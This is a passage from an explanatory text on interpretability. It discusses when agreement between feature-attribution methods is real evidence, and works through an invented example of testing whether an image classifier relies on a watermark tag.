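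They also checked that the explanations didn't agree merely because they had all become meaningless. A good explanation should ignore random columns, so they added some to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these columns in its top five for 11.8 percent of examples after ordinary training and 9.1 percent after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on a table of bank customers, the share fell from 43.1 percent to under 1 percent. This is encouraging, though it only shows that the methods ignore columns with no information.

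Training for agreement can't resolve a conflict between methods about an existing model, because it produces a different model. The new networks were closer to linear, which probably makes them easier to explain, and that may justify losing two points of accuracy when training a model from scratch. Nobody has shown that the approach works on images. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves say that agreement doesn't make a model more interpretable.

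Agreement between methods is evidence that a map is correct only if the methods could have disagreed. In a ReLU network without biases, Input times Gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compute the same thing, so three matching maps are no more evidence than one. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. All four methods in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study partly highlighted the hospital tag in networks that ignored it, so a user who took a vote among them would have been more confident in the wrong answer.

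### Worked example: a text tag in the corner

The following example and its numbers are made up. A classifier sorts photographs of vehicles. Many of the ferry photographs in its training set came from one agency, which prints its name in white letters in the bottom corner. The developer wonders whether the classifier recognises ferries or the agency's name.

The tag covers 2 percent of the image. In a SmoothGrad map of a tagged ferry, it gets 1 percent of the total absolute attribution. In an Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline, it gets 20 percent. There are two plausible explanations:

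- **The classifier relies on the tag.** The tag's effect on the ferry score has levelled off, so small changes to the letters no longer matter and SmoothGrad misses them.
- **The classifier hardly uses the tag.** White letters are as far from the black baseline as a pixel can be, so Integrated Gradients multiplies small gradients by the largest possible number. Taking absolute values then stops positive and negative scores from cancelling.

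Both explanations fit both maps, so a third map is unlikely to help. The developer can instead test the classifier directly. In the first test, she takes 200 tagged photographs that the classifier labels "ferry" and fills in the tag using the surrounding pixels. As a control, she fills in a patch of the same size in another corner. In the second test, she takes 500 untagged photographs that the classifier labels as something else and pastes the tag onto them. As a control, she pastes on a different word in the same white letters.

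| Change | Photographs | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tag | 200 | 76 (38%) stopped being "ferry" |
| Fill in another corner | 200 | 6 (3%) stopped being "ferry" |
| Paste the tag | 500 | 310 (62%) became "ferry" |
| Paste a different word | 500 | 15 (3%) became "ferry" |

The classifier relies on the tag. Damage to the image can't explain the result, because the same damage elsewhere had little effect. White text in general can't explain it either. The 62 percent falls between the cut-offs of 10 and 85 percent that Adebayo and colleagues used, but they chose those to get clear-cut networks for an experiment, so a developer should worry at figures well below 85 percent.

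Both tests are necessary because they can give different results. If removing the tag had changed almost nothing but pasting it onto trucks had made the classifier label them as ferries, the tag would be enough to produce the label but not required for it, since the classifier could also recognise the ship. If removing the tag had changed the predictions but pasting it had not, the classifier would probably need the tag together with something else, such as water.

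To find out whether either map could have been trusted, the developer trains two more networks. The first is trained on photographs in which every ferry has the tag and nothing else does. The second is trained on photographs in which half of every class has the tag, so it carries no information about the class. She confirms by pasting the tag into photographs that the first network uses it and the second doesn't, and then maps the same tagged ferries with both networks. Integrated Gradients gives the tag 22 percent of the attribution in the network that uses it and 18 percent in the one that doesn't. SmoothGrad gives it 1 percent in both. The original figure of 20 percent was therefore almost no evidence either way, even though the suspicion it raised was correct. If Integrated Gradients had given the tag only 3 percent in the second network, it would have been a reasonable way to screen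 later versions of the classifier for tags like this one.

The tests that removed and pasted the tag took 2,100 runs of the classifier, including the controls and the original images. A single noise-averaged Integrated Gradients map can need more runs than that. The developer should crop the tag out of the training photographs, retrain the classifier, and repeat both tests on it.
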